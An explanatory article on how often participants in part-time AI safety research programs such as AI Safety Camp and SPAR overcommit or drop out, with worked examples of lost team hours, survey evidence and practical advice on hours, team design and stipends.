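# Dropout and overcommitment in part-time AI safety research programs such as AI Safety Camp

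## How AI Safety Camp works and how much time it asks for

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online program in which small teams work for about three months on projects meant to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Some projects are technical, such as studies of how a language model arrives at its answers. Others concern law, policy or advocacy, including campaigns to pause AI development. Participants can take part alongside a job or degree, and agree to a minimum number of hours a week when they join. Similar programs include SPAR, which pairs mentees with mentors for three-month research projects.

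These programs depend on participants giving the hours they agreed to. Some promise more time than their other obligations leave them, then fall behind or stop turning up, and their teammates have to take on the work. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, and most of it consists of program rules, organizers' posts and participants' recollections. The rules are the most reliable of these sources, and AISC has published its own for each recent edition.

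The camp is mainly for people who want to find out whether AI safety work suits them. In its funding case for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp described itself as primarily a training program where people learn by trying out a role on a concrete project with others. In an earlier appeal, for the 10th edition, it listed flexible hours among the advantages of the part-time format, since participants can work from their own time zone alongside a degree or day job while they test their fit for a career in the field. The organizers also want to reach people outside the field's traditional hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

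Participants have made a similar case. One commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a post about the program's funding, that the online, part-time format made the camp much easier to join and required much less commitment, which suits people who are still unsure. The same person had got more out of MATS, a full-time, in-person program. Erik Leklem, who joined an 11th-edition project while working in national security for the US government, commented on a later fundraiser that the camp had helped push him towards a full-time move into AI safety. Both comments were posted on appeals for money, where satisfied participants are more likely to write than disappointed ones, but they do show that the format attracts people who already have other commitments during the week.

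### One edition, from proposal to presentation

The 11th edition ran from January to April 2026, but preparations began the previous September. In its call for project leads, AI Safety Camp asked people with a project idea and some relevant experience to send in a proposal by September 28, 2025. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organizer and comments on their draft. The organizers then judged only the revised proposal, which was due on October 19.

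AI Safety Camp considered how each proposed project would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do it in three months, and whether it might do harm, most likely by speeding up AI development. The camp also considered whether the applicant had the skills, the commitment and "enough time to spend on this" to follow through as project lead, because it would recruit other people based on that person's plan. In one of the camp's proposal templates, leads state how many hours a week, on average, they commit to the project. The camp publishes the final plan on its website, so applicants can check the lead's commitment before making their own.

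The next stage was team applications, which the organizers had planned to open on October 25 and close on November 16. Both dates slipped by a week. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects and gives November 1 as the opening date, and its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum confirms November 23 as the deadline. Applicants could name particular projects or fill in one general application for all of them.

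Project leads then had until December 21 to pick their teams. Before 2024, the organizers were much more involved in this. Reviewing applications took more of their time than any other part of running the camp, and reviewers were often unsure how to judge someone's fit for a project with unusual requirements. The organizers therefore handed selection over to the project leads, who now write their own questions, hold the interviews and decide whom to accept.

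The edition opened with a weekend on January 10 and 11. Project work ran for 14 weeks, from January 12 to April 19. Each team met once a week, and members planned the rest of their hours themselves. The organizers scheduled final presentations for April 24 to 27, probably as an online conference. Some teams continue after the official period, though the camp advises people not to commit at the start to anything beyond it.

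Someone who applied on the last possible day was estimating how much free time they would have from seven weeks to 21 weeks after applying.

### Project leads, coordinators and team members

The project lead, called the research lead up to the 2025 edition, proposes the project, picks the team and guides the work. Research plans tend to fail, and when one does, the lead decides what the team does next. Leads also do research alongside the rest of the team, so a team whose lead runs short of time loses research work as well as guidance.

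One year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or a completed training program, including an earlier AISC, is enough to qualify someone to lead a research project. A lead may therefore be only slightly more experienced than their team, and may never have managed one before.

In the 2023 and 2024 editions, every team also had a team coordinator. AI Safety Camp's call for leads for 2024 described the coordinator as the team's operations person, who makes sure meetings are on the calendar and checks in with individuals about their tasks. The camp expected this to take little time on most projects, and the lead could also fill the role. Of all the roles, this was the only one whose ordinary duties would reveal that a teammate had gone silent. The calls for leads for 2025 and 2026 do not include it. Under the proposal template, administrative help is optional and final responsibility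 stays with the leads. If they delegate the scheduling of meetings and that person fails, they must be ready to step in.

Everyone else is a team member, chosen for relevant skills, understanding and commitment. According to the template, teams normally have three to five people, including the lead. In the 10th edition, for example, Chris Gerrby and four others worked on a growth strategy for the campaign group PauseAI, according to AI Safety Camp's published list of results.

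### How large the camp is

The 9th edition, in early 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen. According to AI Safety Camp, it had the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition so far. The previous eight editions brought together 251 people in 74 teams, or about 31 people per edition, so the 9th had roughly five times the average number of participants.

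In a fundraising post written while the same edition was under way, AI Safety Camp counted 130 participants in 26 projects. The difference between this and the later figure of 159 doesn't reflect dropout, because the smaller number came first. The 130 probably leaves out the project leads. Adding one lead for each project gives 156, and a few projects with two leads would account for the rest.

Two organizers could not follow 159 participants closely. They told prospective leads for 2024 that the project would be entirely in the leads' hands and that the organizers were "just there at the start". The cheapest budget they offered donors for the 10th edition covered starting the program but not continuous support for teams once projects had begun. An organizer later agreed, in the comments under that funding appeal, that they had only just raised enough for a budget version. If a team member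 stopped responding in February, the lead therefore had to deal with it, and nobody outside the team might well know.

### The minimum hours

The minimum has moved down and up again over four editions.

| Edition | Project period | Team members, hours a week | Project leads, hours a week | Team member's minimum for the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (2023) | March 4 – June 18 | At least 10 | No separate figure | About 150 hours |
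| 9th (2024) | January 15 – April 28 | At least 5, more on some projects | No separate figure | 75 hours |
| 10th (2025) | January 13 – April 25 | 10 or more | At least 10 | About 150 hours |
| 11th (2026) | January 12 – April 19 | 10 | At least 10 | 140 hours |

For 2023, AI Safety Camp asked every team member for at least ten hours a week, including weekly meetings and communication with teammates. For 2024, it halved that minimum to five hours. The typical participant that year probably promised more, since individual projects could require more hours and leads could prefer applicants with more time.

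AI Safety Camp's call for its 2025 edition required project leads to commit at least ten hours a week but gave no number for anyone else. The figure for team members appears in a comment under the list of projects for that edition. Asked whether someone could do several projects at once, an organizer replied that joining a team means "making a promise to spend 10 or more hours per week" on its project, and that a person may make that promise for only one project.

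The organizer explained that when the camp had let people join more than one team, they usually turned out not to have time for both and dropped out of one. The organizer gave no count, so "usually" rests on memory, though the organizer was in a position to see it happen. This is a rare case of the camp publicly linking a rule to dropout. People may still help a second team informally. The camp also tightened its limit on project leads at about the same time. In 2024 one person could lead two projects, though the organizers advised against it, and from 2025 a person could lead only one.

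The organizers gave no reason in any of these announcements for lowering the minimum to five hours in 2024, or for returning to ten.

Each team member in the 2026 edition committed to at least ten hours a week for 14 weeks. That is 140 hours, or three and a half 40-hour weeks. A typical AISC team of four, with each member working the minimum, puts in 560 hours over the 14 weeks. This is about as much labor as one full-time researcher would provide, divided among four people who each have other commitments.

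It is less clear than it used to be whether the ten hours include meetings. The 2023 rule included them. One passage of the 2024 announcement included them in the five hours, but in another, applicants were asked to join the weekly calls and block out five hours of work. The 2026 wording, ten hours a week "and join weekly meetings", could mean either. If a one-hour weekly meeting is extra, the total is 154 hours. The opening weekend and the final presentations fall outside the 14 weeks in either case.

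A 12th edition is planned, but it is unknown whether it will keep the ten-hour minimum. Early in 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked donors for at least $20,000, and ideally $90,000, to run it. The appeal doesn't give dates or weekly hours. No call for applications appears to have followed by early December 2026, although team applications for each of the three previous editions had closed by that point in the year.

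### Promised hours and hours worked

All the figures above are promised hours, the weekly hours a participant agrees to when joining. Hours worked are the weekly hours the participant actually spends on the project, including meetings. A gap between the two can have quite different causes.

Overcommitment means promising more hours than one's other obligations leave free. A doctoral student who promises ten hours a week when teaching and a thesis leave her six is overcommitted before the project starts, even if she makes up the difference for a while by sleeping less. A teammate who makes the same promise and has ten free hours, but loses interest and works four, is behind without being overcommitted.

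Dropout means leaving a project before it ends, whether or not the person announces it. The attrition rate is the share of participants who drop out. An overcommitted participant may instead stay until the final presentation but do only half the work she promised. The attrition rate would not include her, even though her team lost 70 of her 140 hours.

Only the hours that participants promise are easy to look up. In these calls, the organizers never ask participants to record the hours they work.

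## Why promised hours fall short and what that does to a team

AI Safety Camp has not published a dropout rate for any edition. Its organizers' comments on lost time are scattered through write-ups, funding appeals and comment threads. The first camp, in 2018, accepted 25 people, four of whom (16 percent) were then unable to join. The camp was held in person at the time, and these four never attended, which is different from leaving a project halfway.

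The most direct statement about overcommitment from anyone who ran the program is still the organizer's remark that people who joined two projects usually dropped out of one. Day jobs are mentioned mainly as a reason to join. But in a fundraiser for the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp acknowledged that paid work competes with research, arguing that stipends let young researchers concentrate on their projects "without having to take on side-gigs".

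Arb Research, a consultancy co-founded by a camp alumnus, assessed the program in 2024 at the organizers' request. It surveyed participants from all editions, of whom 24, about a tenth, replied. It also tracked the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Very few respondents reported bad experiences, and those who did complained about team organization and unsuccessful projects. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who dropped out are probably the least likely to answer a survey. Arb wanted to know how many new researchers the camp produced, so it counted publications and career changes, and it assumed that the camp did participants no harm. Such data would not show that someone had spent three months covering for an absent teammate.

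AI Safety Camp collected older, more detailed feedback from 21 participants after a camp in the Czech Republic. The feedback is undated, but the place and format match those of the second camp, which *What is the AI Safety Camp?* describes as seven weeks of online preparation in small groups followed by ten days together in October 2018.

The seven weeks of preparation resembled today's AISC much more than the ten days in person did. Participants rated the preparation 3.33 out of 5 on average, and the in-person part 4.48. Ten of the 21 thought the preparation was too light, and two thought it was too intense. One wrote that their team easily fell out of sync because members were "traveling, moving or being busy otherwise". Another admitted doing less than they should have, and supposed that everyone else had too.

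The difference in ratings also had other causes. Some participants found the choice of topics confusing, and some found it hard to do mathematics over video calls. Still, it is rare to be able to compare the same teams working remotely and then in person.

### The estimate made at application

Someone who applies to AISC in November has to guess how busy they will be until April. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

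For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing honors theses to predict, as accurately as they could, when they would hand them in, and also when they would do so if everything went as badly as possible. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 days in the worst case. They took an average of 55.5 days, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted.

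In another experiment, people thought aloud while making a prediction. About three quarters of those thoughts were about plans for the task ahead, and only 7 percent were about their own past experience. When the researchers had students recall how earlier assignments had gone and connect this to the current one, the excess optimism largely disappeared.

The students were predicting when they would finish one task, whereas an AISC applicant promises a number of hours every week. But free hours in January often depend on something else ending on time. Suppose a student plans to submit a thesis the day before project work starts and submits it about three weeks late, the average delay in the experiment. If the thesis takes up all the time meant for the camp, the student has missed 30 of 140 promised hours by early February. An employee who has the same evenings free all year has much less to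 predict. The experiments are a reason to expect promises to be too high on average, but they don't measure by how much.

Selection may add to the problem. If a lead favors applicants with more time, as the 2024 rules allowed, someone who honestly offers six hours may lose a place to someone who offers twelve but will work only six. Even if nobody exaggerates, a lead who picks the highest offers will tend to pick people who have overestimated how much time they have.

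### A bad week at work

A promise that is right on average can still fail in particular weeks. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and has ten left for the camp. If the job needs five extra hours, an increase of an eighth, the time left for the camp falls by half. If this happens in four weeks out of 14, the project loses 20 hours, a seventh of the total, unless the person makes them up later.

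When commitments conflict, participants usually cut their project hours, because missing a deadline at work or in a degree has consequences that missing an evening of volunteer research does not. AISC's flexible hours help participants catch up after a bad week but also make the work easier to put off. Apart from the weekly meeting, participants may have no fixed project time to protect when a manager asks for something.

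Chris Leong, who led a project on AI systems that give wise advice, wrote in a comment on the camp's fundraiser that the weekly meetings had kept Leong accountable. Several times, Leong had finished work that would otherwise have waited until the next day. This is one person's account, written in support of the camp. As a project lead, Leong could hardly skip the meeting, whereas a team member with nothing to show that week can send apologies.

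### The low cost of leaving

Most people who abandon an AI Safety Camp (AISC) project don't lose income or fail a course. When AISC invited project leads for 2026, it had no money for stipends and said a new grant would at best cover participants in low-income countries. For the 2023 edition, it could not commit to paying team members because a confirmed grant had fallen through.

Even when participants are paid, the amount is modest. The fundraiser for the 11th edition gives the usual stipend as $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per lead, offered only to people who say it would help their work. For 140 hours, $1,000 is about $7 an hour. The organizers wrote that stipends "act as a commitment device", which is plausible, but they gave no comparison of paid and unpaid participants. They also put stipends last in the budget, to be funded only if the camp raised $300,000. Because a stipend is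 not tied to recorded hours, it may keep someone on the team without getting them to work more.

The organizers don't grade anyone either. One of them recalled in 2022 that in the camp's early days they had discussed evaluating participants so that they could recommend some to senior researchers. They decided against it because people might feel watched and start competing. That seems sensible for a program built on collaboration, but it also means that a participant who does very little gets no bad mark. The lead may well remember, though, and someone who hopes for a job in a small field has reason to care about that.

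Leaving is even easier on a remote team, because someone who quits can stop opening the messages. One participant in the 2018 camp wrote that the worst moment was when a teammate abandoned the project but remained their roommate, which they called "awkward". The embarrassment of sharing a room evidently wasn't enough to keep that teammate on the project, so the remote format doesn't explain all dropout.

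### What the rest of the team loses

In this invented example, four people each promise ten hours a week for 14 weeks. Two keep the promise, one leaves after week 4, and one averages five hours a week. Meetings and messages take each active member 2.5 hours a week.

| | Promised hours | Hours worked | Of which project work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 140 | 140 | 105 |
| Second member | 140 | 140 | 105 |
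| Third member, leaves after week 4 | 140 | 40 | 30 |
| Fourth member, averages 5 hours | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| Team | 560 | 390 | 275 |

The team has lost 170 hours, or 30 percent of what it was promised. If everyone had kept their promise, 420 hours would have been left for project work after meetings and messages. The team got 275, which is 35 percent less. Project work fell by a larger share than total hours because meetings take about as long for a member who is short of time as for anyone else. When the fourth member goes from ten hours a week to five, their project work falls by two thirds, from 7.5 hours a week to 2.5.

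From week 5 on, the team is short by 15 hours a week. To make up the difference, the two reliable members would each have to work 17.5 hours a week on top of a job or a degree. They are more likely to shrink the project or fall behind themselves.

One departure among four people is a plausible assumption. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that the organizers of another remote program set a target attrition rate of 33 percent, which people with experience of similar programs had called respectable.

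Team members' hours are also not interchangeable. If the third member was preparing data for the second to analyze, the second may have ten free hours and nothing useful to do. The lead then has to take over the missing task or find someone who can, which in a small team takes time from the lead's own research.

The timing of a departure also matters. A newcomer spends much of the first month reading, so most of the third member's 40 hours may have gone into knowledge the team lost when that member left. A replacement would have to do the same reading, and perhaps work out what some undocumented code was for. It also takes time to be sure that someone has left, and if a team waits through two missed meetings before it reassigns the work, a seventh of the project period has passed. These steps are plausible, but the 2018 participants did not describe delays and rework in this much detail.

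Some participants described being on teams that struggled. On one team, one person never arrived and another lost interest in the topic. Another participant complained of a teammate who contributed little and was often distracted or absent, and another felt guilty that their team worked less well than others. The answers are anonymous and grouped by question, so several may be about the same team, and they can't show how many teams were affected. At least one depleted team kept going. A participant praised a teammate who had worked hard throughout, "even when we effectively lost half our team".

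By then some participants expected teammates to drop out. Asked about the ideal team size, 14 of the 20 who answered chose four, and one explained that somebody was fairly likely to drop out. The organizers of the first camp had also recommended at most four, but because a team of five had split in two when its topic was too small for everyone. An extra member protects a team against dropout but may have too little to do if everyone stays.

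### Two teams from 2023

Public information about time spent is available for two projects in the 2023 edition. Jeremy Gillen led one on soft optimization, the study of AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. During an argument in early 2024 about whether the camp deserved funding, a critic estimated that the team's final post had taken 24 person-weeks, assuming four people worked half-time for 12 weeks and not counting Gillen's time.

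A member of the team replied that this was far too high and guessed 12 to 15 person-weeks instead. They had spent around ten hours a week on the project, the minimum that year. They added that the team were beginners who had spent a lot of time learning about the topic, that working part-time had been difficult, and that people should take this into account when judging the results.

The critic had assumed a 20-hour week, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody on the team broke a promise. But the member's figure isn't a measurement of the team's hours. Four people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks produce exactly 12 person-weeks, and five people produce 15. AI Safety Camp (2023) lists five members besides Gillen in its project summaries, and the edition lasted 15 weeks, so the minimum of ten hours a week from each would have come to nearly 19 person-weeks. The member may have multiplied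 their own hours by the size of the team. They offered to ask the others how much time they had spent, which would have been better evidence.

The other project, Cyborgism, explored ways of using language models to extend human thinking. Its lead, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, fell ill at the start and afterwards often had to put other commitments first. According to the same summaries, the eleven team members still worked on six main projects, with regular advice from an outside collaborator. GPT-4 wrote most of the Cyborgism summary, so its praise for participants who "went above and beyond" should count for little. The account of the lead's absence is more credible, since a team would have no obvious reason to make that up about itself.

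The lead's other commitments may have been overcommitment, but the illness was not. The team had eleven people, several projects and an experienced adviser, so it could carry on without much of its lead's time. That would have been much harder for a team of four whose only research plan was written by the missing lead.

### When leaving is a good result

AISC exists partly to let people test whether the work suits them, so some departures may mean that the program is working. An independent alignment researcher who interviewed a sample of participants and mentors in early 2022 found that some participants had concluded that alignment research wasn't for them, and counted this as a success. The interviewer roughly estimated that testing fit accounted for 35 percent of the camp's value and the research itself for 15 percent. An organizer replied that this matched their impression of the first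 five editions.

An organizer wrote in early 2024 that one participant in the previous edition regretted joining, because they could have learned more by spending the time on other things. If that person had known this by week 4, stopping would have been better for them, which is a good argument for letting people leave without shame.

However, the interviewees had attended the camp and then decided against the career. The interviewer's account doesn't indicate that they left their projects early, and people can learn that research doesn't suit them and still finish what they agreed to do. In the invented team, the third member gets 100 hours back by leaving after week 4, but the teammates lose those 100 hours and any work that depended on them. The teammates are also testing their fit. Someone whose first research project fails because two colleagues left may conclude that they are bad at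 research, even though the cause was understaffing.

The argument also works less well for people who leave because they are overcommitted. An engineer who quits because ten hours of research on top of a 40-hour job was too much has learned that they can't fit in both, but much less about whether they would enjoy the same work full-time or be good at it. They may give up on the idea for the wrong reason. Arb suggested studying why some participants never moved into AI safety, and whether they lacked interest or failed to get funding. Asking people who drop out a similar question would help separate those who learned that the work didn't suit them from those who ran out of time.

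Even when leaving is right for the participant, the way they leave makes a big difference to the team. If they tell the lead in week 4 that the work isn't for them, the team can reduce the project's scope with ten weeks left. The team may lose several of those weeks waiting for a reply if the participant just goes quiet.

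## What applicants and project leads can do

AI Safety Camp sets a minimum number of hours and leaves most other decisions about time to applicants and project leads. Leads have published little about how they manage time, since their reports are mainly about results. Newcomers therefore have to infer much of the practical advice from how teams lose hours, and nobody appears to have measured whether following that advice reduces dropout.

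### Before applying

AI Safety Camp told applicants for 2024 to block out their weekly hours, and that advice still makes sense. It means choosing particular evenings instead of hoping that some will be free.

AISC has no rule for how applicants should estimate the time they can commit. Given the planning fallacy, they should probably count the free hours in last month's calendar instead of picturing an ideal week. For example, someone with a 40-hour job who applies in November might imagine three free evenings of two hours each and four hours on Saturday, for a total of ten hours a week. They would then check that estimate against October, counting only the hours they could have spent on research.

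| Week in October | What happened | Usable hours |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing unusual | 10 |
| Second | Two late evenings at work | 6 |
| Third | A birthday on Saturday | 7 |
| Fourth | A weekend away | 5 |
| Average | | 7 |

They also know that they will be on holiday for one of the 14 project weeks and that a product launch will take up all their free time in another. Seven hours in each of the other 12 weeks makes 84 hours, 56 short of the 140 they would be promising. They should subtract only exceptional weeks like these two, because the average already accounts for late evenings and weekends away.

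An applicant could make up the difference by taking seven days of annual leave, or most of it by giving up another activity that takes four hours a week. An applicant who can do neither should decline. Students should also check how busy they were in the same months of the previous year, because their free time in October is a poor guide to their free time in a spring with exams.

Applicants can also test whether they have time for the program before they apply. Team applications for the 11th edition were open for about three weeks, long enough for applicants to spend ten hours a week reading about a project's topic and see whether their evenings stayed free. The reading would also improve their application.

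Someone who has only six hours free can't easily ask for a smaller role, because the ten-hour minimum applies to every team member. They could wait for a quieter year or offer a lead informal help, such as commenting on drafts. The organizers have let people help a second team this way, so a lead may well accept the same help from someone who isn't on a team.

Declining is harder when a project seems to need you. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an organizer describes taking on the group while already busy and stressed, because it felt as though nobody else would. The organizer thought this had probably made the work less fun for the rest of the team, and called it "totally predictable". An AISC applicant can make the same mistake, although joining a research team differs from running a student group.

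### Choosing the team

In 2024, AI Safety Camp allowed project leads to favor applicants with more time, but doing so risks rewarding people who overestimate their availability. A better approach, which the camp doesn't prescribe, is to tell applicants that offering more than the minimum time won't help them, and then ask what they based their estimate on.

Leads have to do this quickly. Ellen's appeal to donors, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, reports that the 10th edition received 405 applications for 32 projects, or nearly 13 per project even if everyone applied to only one. Leads could still fit a few questions about time into the interviews they already hold.

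The lead can ask applicants what else they will be doing between January and April, and which weeks they already know will be busy. The lead can also ask when they last spent ten hours a week on something outside their job or degree, and how long they kept it up. Having done this for two months is better evidence that someone will stay with a project than sounding keen. An applicant who has never tried may still be a good choice, but the lead might start them on a task that others can finish.

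Other AISC projects count as obligations too. AI Safety Camp's published results for the 10th edition list four names on two teams each, although people could promise the full hours to only one project. These people may have helped informally on the second team, but a lead would still want to know in December which project comes first.

After the interviews, the lead and each new member can write down what they have agreed. Half a page is enough.

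| Subject | Possible wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | Ten hours, including the one-hour meeting | The minimum is an AISC rule; counting the meeting is the lead's interpretation |
| Meeting time | Tuesdays at 17:00 UTC, even in weeks when you have nothing to show | Weekly meetings are an AISC rule; the rest is inference |
| Falling behind | Tell the lead as soon as you expect to miss half your hours in any week | Inference |
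| Leaving | Tell the lead, upload your notes and code, and spend an hour handing over; you don't have to give a reason | Inference |
| Authorship | If the final paper uses your work, you get the credit we agreed on, even if you have left | Inference |

The wording on leaving is deliberately mild because people who expect an awkward conversation are more likely to put off telling anyone they are leaving. The team then loses weeks of time as well as a member.

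Credit can be complicated even when everyone stays. Abram Demski led a 10th-edition project on his own research agenda. According to AI Safety Camp, all four of his team members helped revise his paper, and two of them became coauthors. That may have been fair, but people on such a team would want to know early what earns authorship, especially someone who leaves in week 8 after doing half the experiments.

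Experienced organizers can also neglect this kind of agreement. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that perhaps the largest mistake the organizers of a six-week program made was not explicitly planning deliverables and timelines or clarifying their team's responsibilities.

### Planning for someone to leave

Leads can prepare for departures before they recruit anyone. Besides the question about the lead's own weekly hours, AI Safety Camp's proposal template has prompts about what could go wrong, the backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. These prompts are optional suggestions for leads who are unsure what to write, but they are the most useful part of the template for dealing with dropout.

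Project leads could design the least ambitious version of their project for a depleted team. The hypothetical team of four ended up with 275 hours of project work instead of 420, so its lead could plan a version that fits into 275 hours and start on the extras only when that version is finished. In its call for 2026 project leads, AI Safety Camp suggested something similar for a different reason, advising people with a very ambitious project to aim for a smaller sub-goal.

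A 10th-edition team of four worked in roughly this order when it studied whether linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity, can detect deception. AI Safety Camp reports that the team submitted a workshop paper in mid-February, after about a month and a half. It spent the next two months on further experiments. Whether or not the team planned it this way, if a member had left in March, it would have lost some of the later experiments but still had the paper.

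When a delegated task that holds up everyone else fails, the lead has to step in. This applies to all such tasks, not just scheduling, which limits how many a project can safely have. Suppose a lead works ten hours a week and spends 2.5 of them on meetings and messages and another 1.5 talking to three members individually. That leaves six hours for research. If a member who contributes 7.5 hours a week leaves, the lead can't fully replace them, even by dropping all their own research.

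The lead may not be able to do the task at all. In another prompt, leads consider which skills the project needs that they don't have, and they can't step in on tasks that require those skills. AISC has no rule about this, but the safest response is to recruit two people who have the skill or to leave the task out of the least ambitious version of the project.

One way to divide a team's work is to give members individual projects. According to AI Safety Camp, the US-based members of a ten-person project on how language models represent concepts worked mainly this way and met once a week to discuss their work. If one of them had left, the others could have carried on, but nobody else would have known the abandoned project well enough to finish it.

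Assigning work to pairs is safer than assigning it to individuals, because if one person left, the other would still understand the work. For example, a six-person team that tried to automate AI safety research spent its early weeks studying an existing system together, then split into three sub-teams of two. A team that works in pairs attempts fewer things at once, however.

Project leads can also have every member learn the hardest part of the work, so that the project doesn't depend on one volunteer for it. One lead in AI Safety Camp's 11th edition planned a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI. In the project description on the camp's page, the lead called choosing topics and writing scripts the hard part and wanted every member to at least try both. The lead expected to pay an outside editor to edit the videos.

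By contrast, an 11th-edition project on methods for testing AI systems listed eight places: three for research, three for building tools, one for promoting the tools and one for a manager who coordinates everything. The research and tool-building groups could each lose a member and keep going. If the manager left, the lead would have to coordinate both groups until someone else took over.

The lead can be the hardest person to replace. AI Safety Camp's project list for its 10th edition included one project that couldn't go ahead until it had a lead. In large projects, several people sometimes share the job. Autostructures, a 16-person project on research tools that use AI, had two co-leads and two facilitators. A team of four can't spare that many people, but the lead can keep the plan in a shared document and arrange for another member to run meetings if the lead falls ill.

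### Noticing trouble early

The camp requires weekly meetings, but a team meeting is a poor place to find out that someone is struggling, because people with little to report can say that things are going fine and let others talk. Demski met individually with each of his four team members almost every week, in addition to giving a weekly talk. At half an hour each, the individual meetings would take a lead two hours a week. AI Safety Camp doesn't say whether they kept anyone from leaving, though two of the four were still meeting with him regularly after the program.

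A busy lead could talk to each person every two weeks and ask for a short written update in between. Including hours worked in the update is useful because nobody else collects this. Members should know that the hours are for planning, because they may otherwise inflate them or feel watched. If a member reports four hours for two weeks in a row, the lead can change the plan before anything is late.

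Up to 2024, team coordinators did some of this checking in, and a lead can still appoint one. There is a good case for choosing someone other than the lead, because the lead may be the one who stops responding.

When a member misses a meeting without warning, the lead should write to them privately within a day or two and suggest a short call. This advice is more common sense than camp policy. The message should make it easy to admit a problem, for example by asking "Is this week too busy, or should we make your part smaller?" rather than why the work isn't done. If the member still hasn't replied by the next meeting, the lead can reassign any work that others are waiting for, while leaving the member a way to rejoin.

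Shrinking a member's task is usually better than losing the member. In the hypothetical team, the member who fell to five hours a week had a third of their original project time, so any task would take them three times as long. Asking them to work harder is unlikely to fix that, so the lead should give them about a third of the task or find them a smaller one.

The lead can also reduce the time a member spends on meetings and messages. If the meeting takes one hour and messages take 1.5, the member could attend the meeting and ignore the messages for a few weeks, which would raise their project work from 2.5 to four hours. This works only if someone tells them at the meeting what they need to know. If the member can't manage even the smaller task, the lead can suggest that they leave on the terms they agreed in December.

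### Do stipends keep people committed?

AI Safety Camp's organizers propose paying participants to strengthen their commitment. They called the camp's stipends a "commitment device", a term that usually means an arrangement people accept now to make it harder to change their minds later. A stipend might make participants feel obliged to spend the free hours they already have on the project. The organizers also argue that stipends can replace side jobs, which would give participants more free hours.

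A team member's $1,000 stipend comes to about $7 an hour, and a lead who works the minimum gets nearly $11 an hour. How much side work $1,000 can replace depends on the person's wage. Someone who earns $20 an hour tutoring could give up 50 hours, or about 3.6 hours a week over 14 weeks, while someone who earns $7 an hour could give up 140 hours, the program's full time commitment. An engineer with a fixed 40-hour contract usually can't trade any hours for the money, so the stipend could only help by making them feel obligated to continue.

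This fits the camp's payment plan, in which Ellen put project leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. For the 10th edition, the first group accounted for up to $36,000 and the second for up to $28,000. Paying everyone else would have cost up to $78,000 more, which the camp didn't have.

In the only detailed account from a recipient, the stipend also seems to have relieved money worries more than it created obligation. In a comment under Ellen's appeal, Chris Leong credited the weekly meetings with creating accountability and wrote that the stipend had reduced Leong's financial stress and made it easier to focus on progress. Another former lead, Tristan Williams, commented that there was "some reasonable doubt that stipends make sense" but didn't explain the doubt, and argued that the organizers should certainly be paid.

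Nobody appears to have tested either effect. A simple comparison of paid and unpaid participants would be misleading, because the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. These people probably have less money, and perhaps less time, than the rest, so the stipend might have helped them even if they dropped out as often as everyone else.

For 2023, AI Safety Camp hoped to offer at least $500 a month, rising to $2,000 for full-time work. Both work out to about $11.50 an hour, so people would have received more money for promising more hours, whether or not they could work them. The campaign group PauseAI also asks for a commitment, averaging about eight hours a week for six months, but its *Volunteer stipends* gives preference to volunteers with a record of consistent contributions. Project leads at AI Safety Camp could look for the same record in an interview,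 though many newcomers won't have one.

For now, leads should plan for an unpaid team. The 11th-edition fundraiser raised $45,115, far less than AI Safety Camp needed for stipends. In its appeal for the 12th edition, the camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing but did not mention stipends.

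## How SPAR and other part-time programs handle time commitments

Like AISC, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) recruits students and professionals who can do remote research part-time. AISC asked every team member in its 11th edition for at least ten hours a week, whereas each SPAR project sets its own hours. Some other part-time programs teach a course instead of running research teams, and two of them have published how many participants finished. Neither SPAR nor AISC appears to have done so.

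### How SPAR sets hours

A SPAR round starts with mentors proposing projects. For the round that began in February 2026, SPAR asked for three-month projects that would take each mentee 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors chose how much of their own time to give, from 2 to 10 hours a week. Mentees then applied to specific projects, and each mentor decided what to ask them and whom to accept. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in that round, so applicants could look for one that fitted their free time.

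SPAR's research period ran from February 16 to May 16, about 13 weeks, so a mentee committed to about 65 hours on a project requiring five hours a week and about 260 on one requiring 20. AISC's minimum was 140 hours. Someone with only six free hours a week can honestly join a small SPAR project and has less reason to claim ten. Mentors can still prefer applicants who offer more time.

A small weekly time commitment is also easier to lose entirely. In its 2025 guidance for mentees, SPAR expected weekly team meetings and a meeting with the mentor every week or two. If each meeting takes an hour, a mentee who commits five hours a week has three left for research in a week with both. Five hours of overtime at work would use up all the time that mentee had set aside, while a mentee who commits 20 hours would still have 13 for research after the same overtime and meetings.

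SPAR applicants had to plan their time slightly less far ahead than AISC applicants. According to the timeline on SPAR's website, applications closed on January 14, so someone applying on the last day had to predict their free time from about five to 17 weeks ahead, compared with seven to 21 weeks for AISC's 11th edition.

Mentors can overcommit too. In its 2025 guidance, SPAR asked mentors to commit in their proposals to a level of involvement, and advised against taking on more mentees than they could supervise at that level. For example, a mentor might have two hours a week for four mentees. A weekly one-hour team meeting and a half-hour individual meeting with each mentee every two weeks would fill that time, leaving none for reading the mentees' written work.

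Mentors can reject every applicant and cancel the project as long as they haven't accepted anyone. This is the best time to back out, since nobody has planned their spring around the project yet. If a mentor runs short of time later, the mentees lose guidance. If an AISC lead does, the team also loses some of the lead's research.

### The 30-hour check

SPAR encourages people to apply to several projects. Its *Advice for applying* reports that in fall 2025, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got into at least one, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Mentors judge each application independently, so one person can receive several offers.

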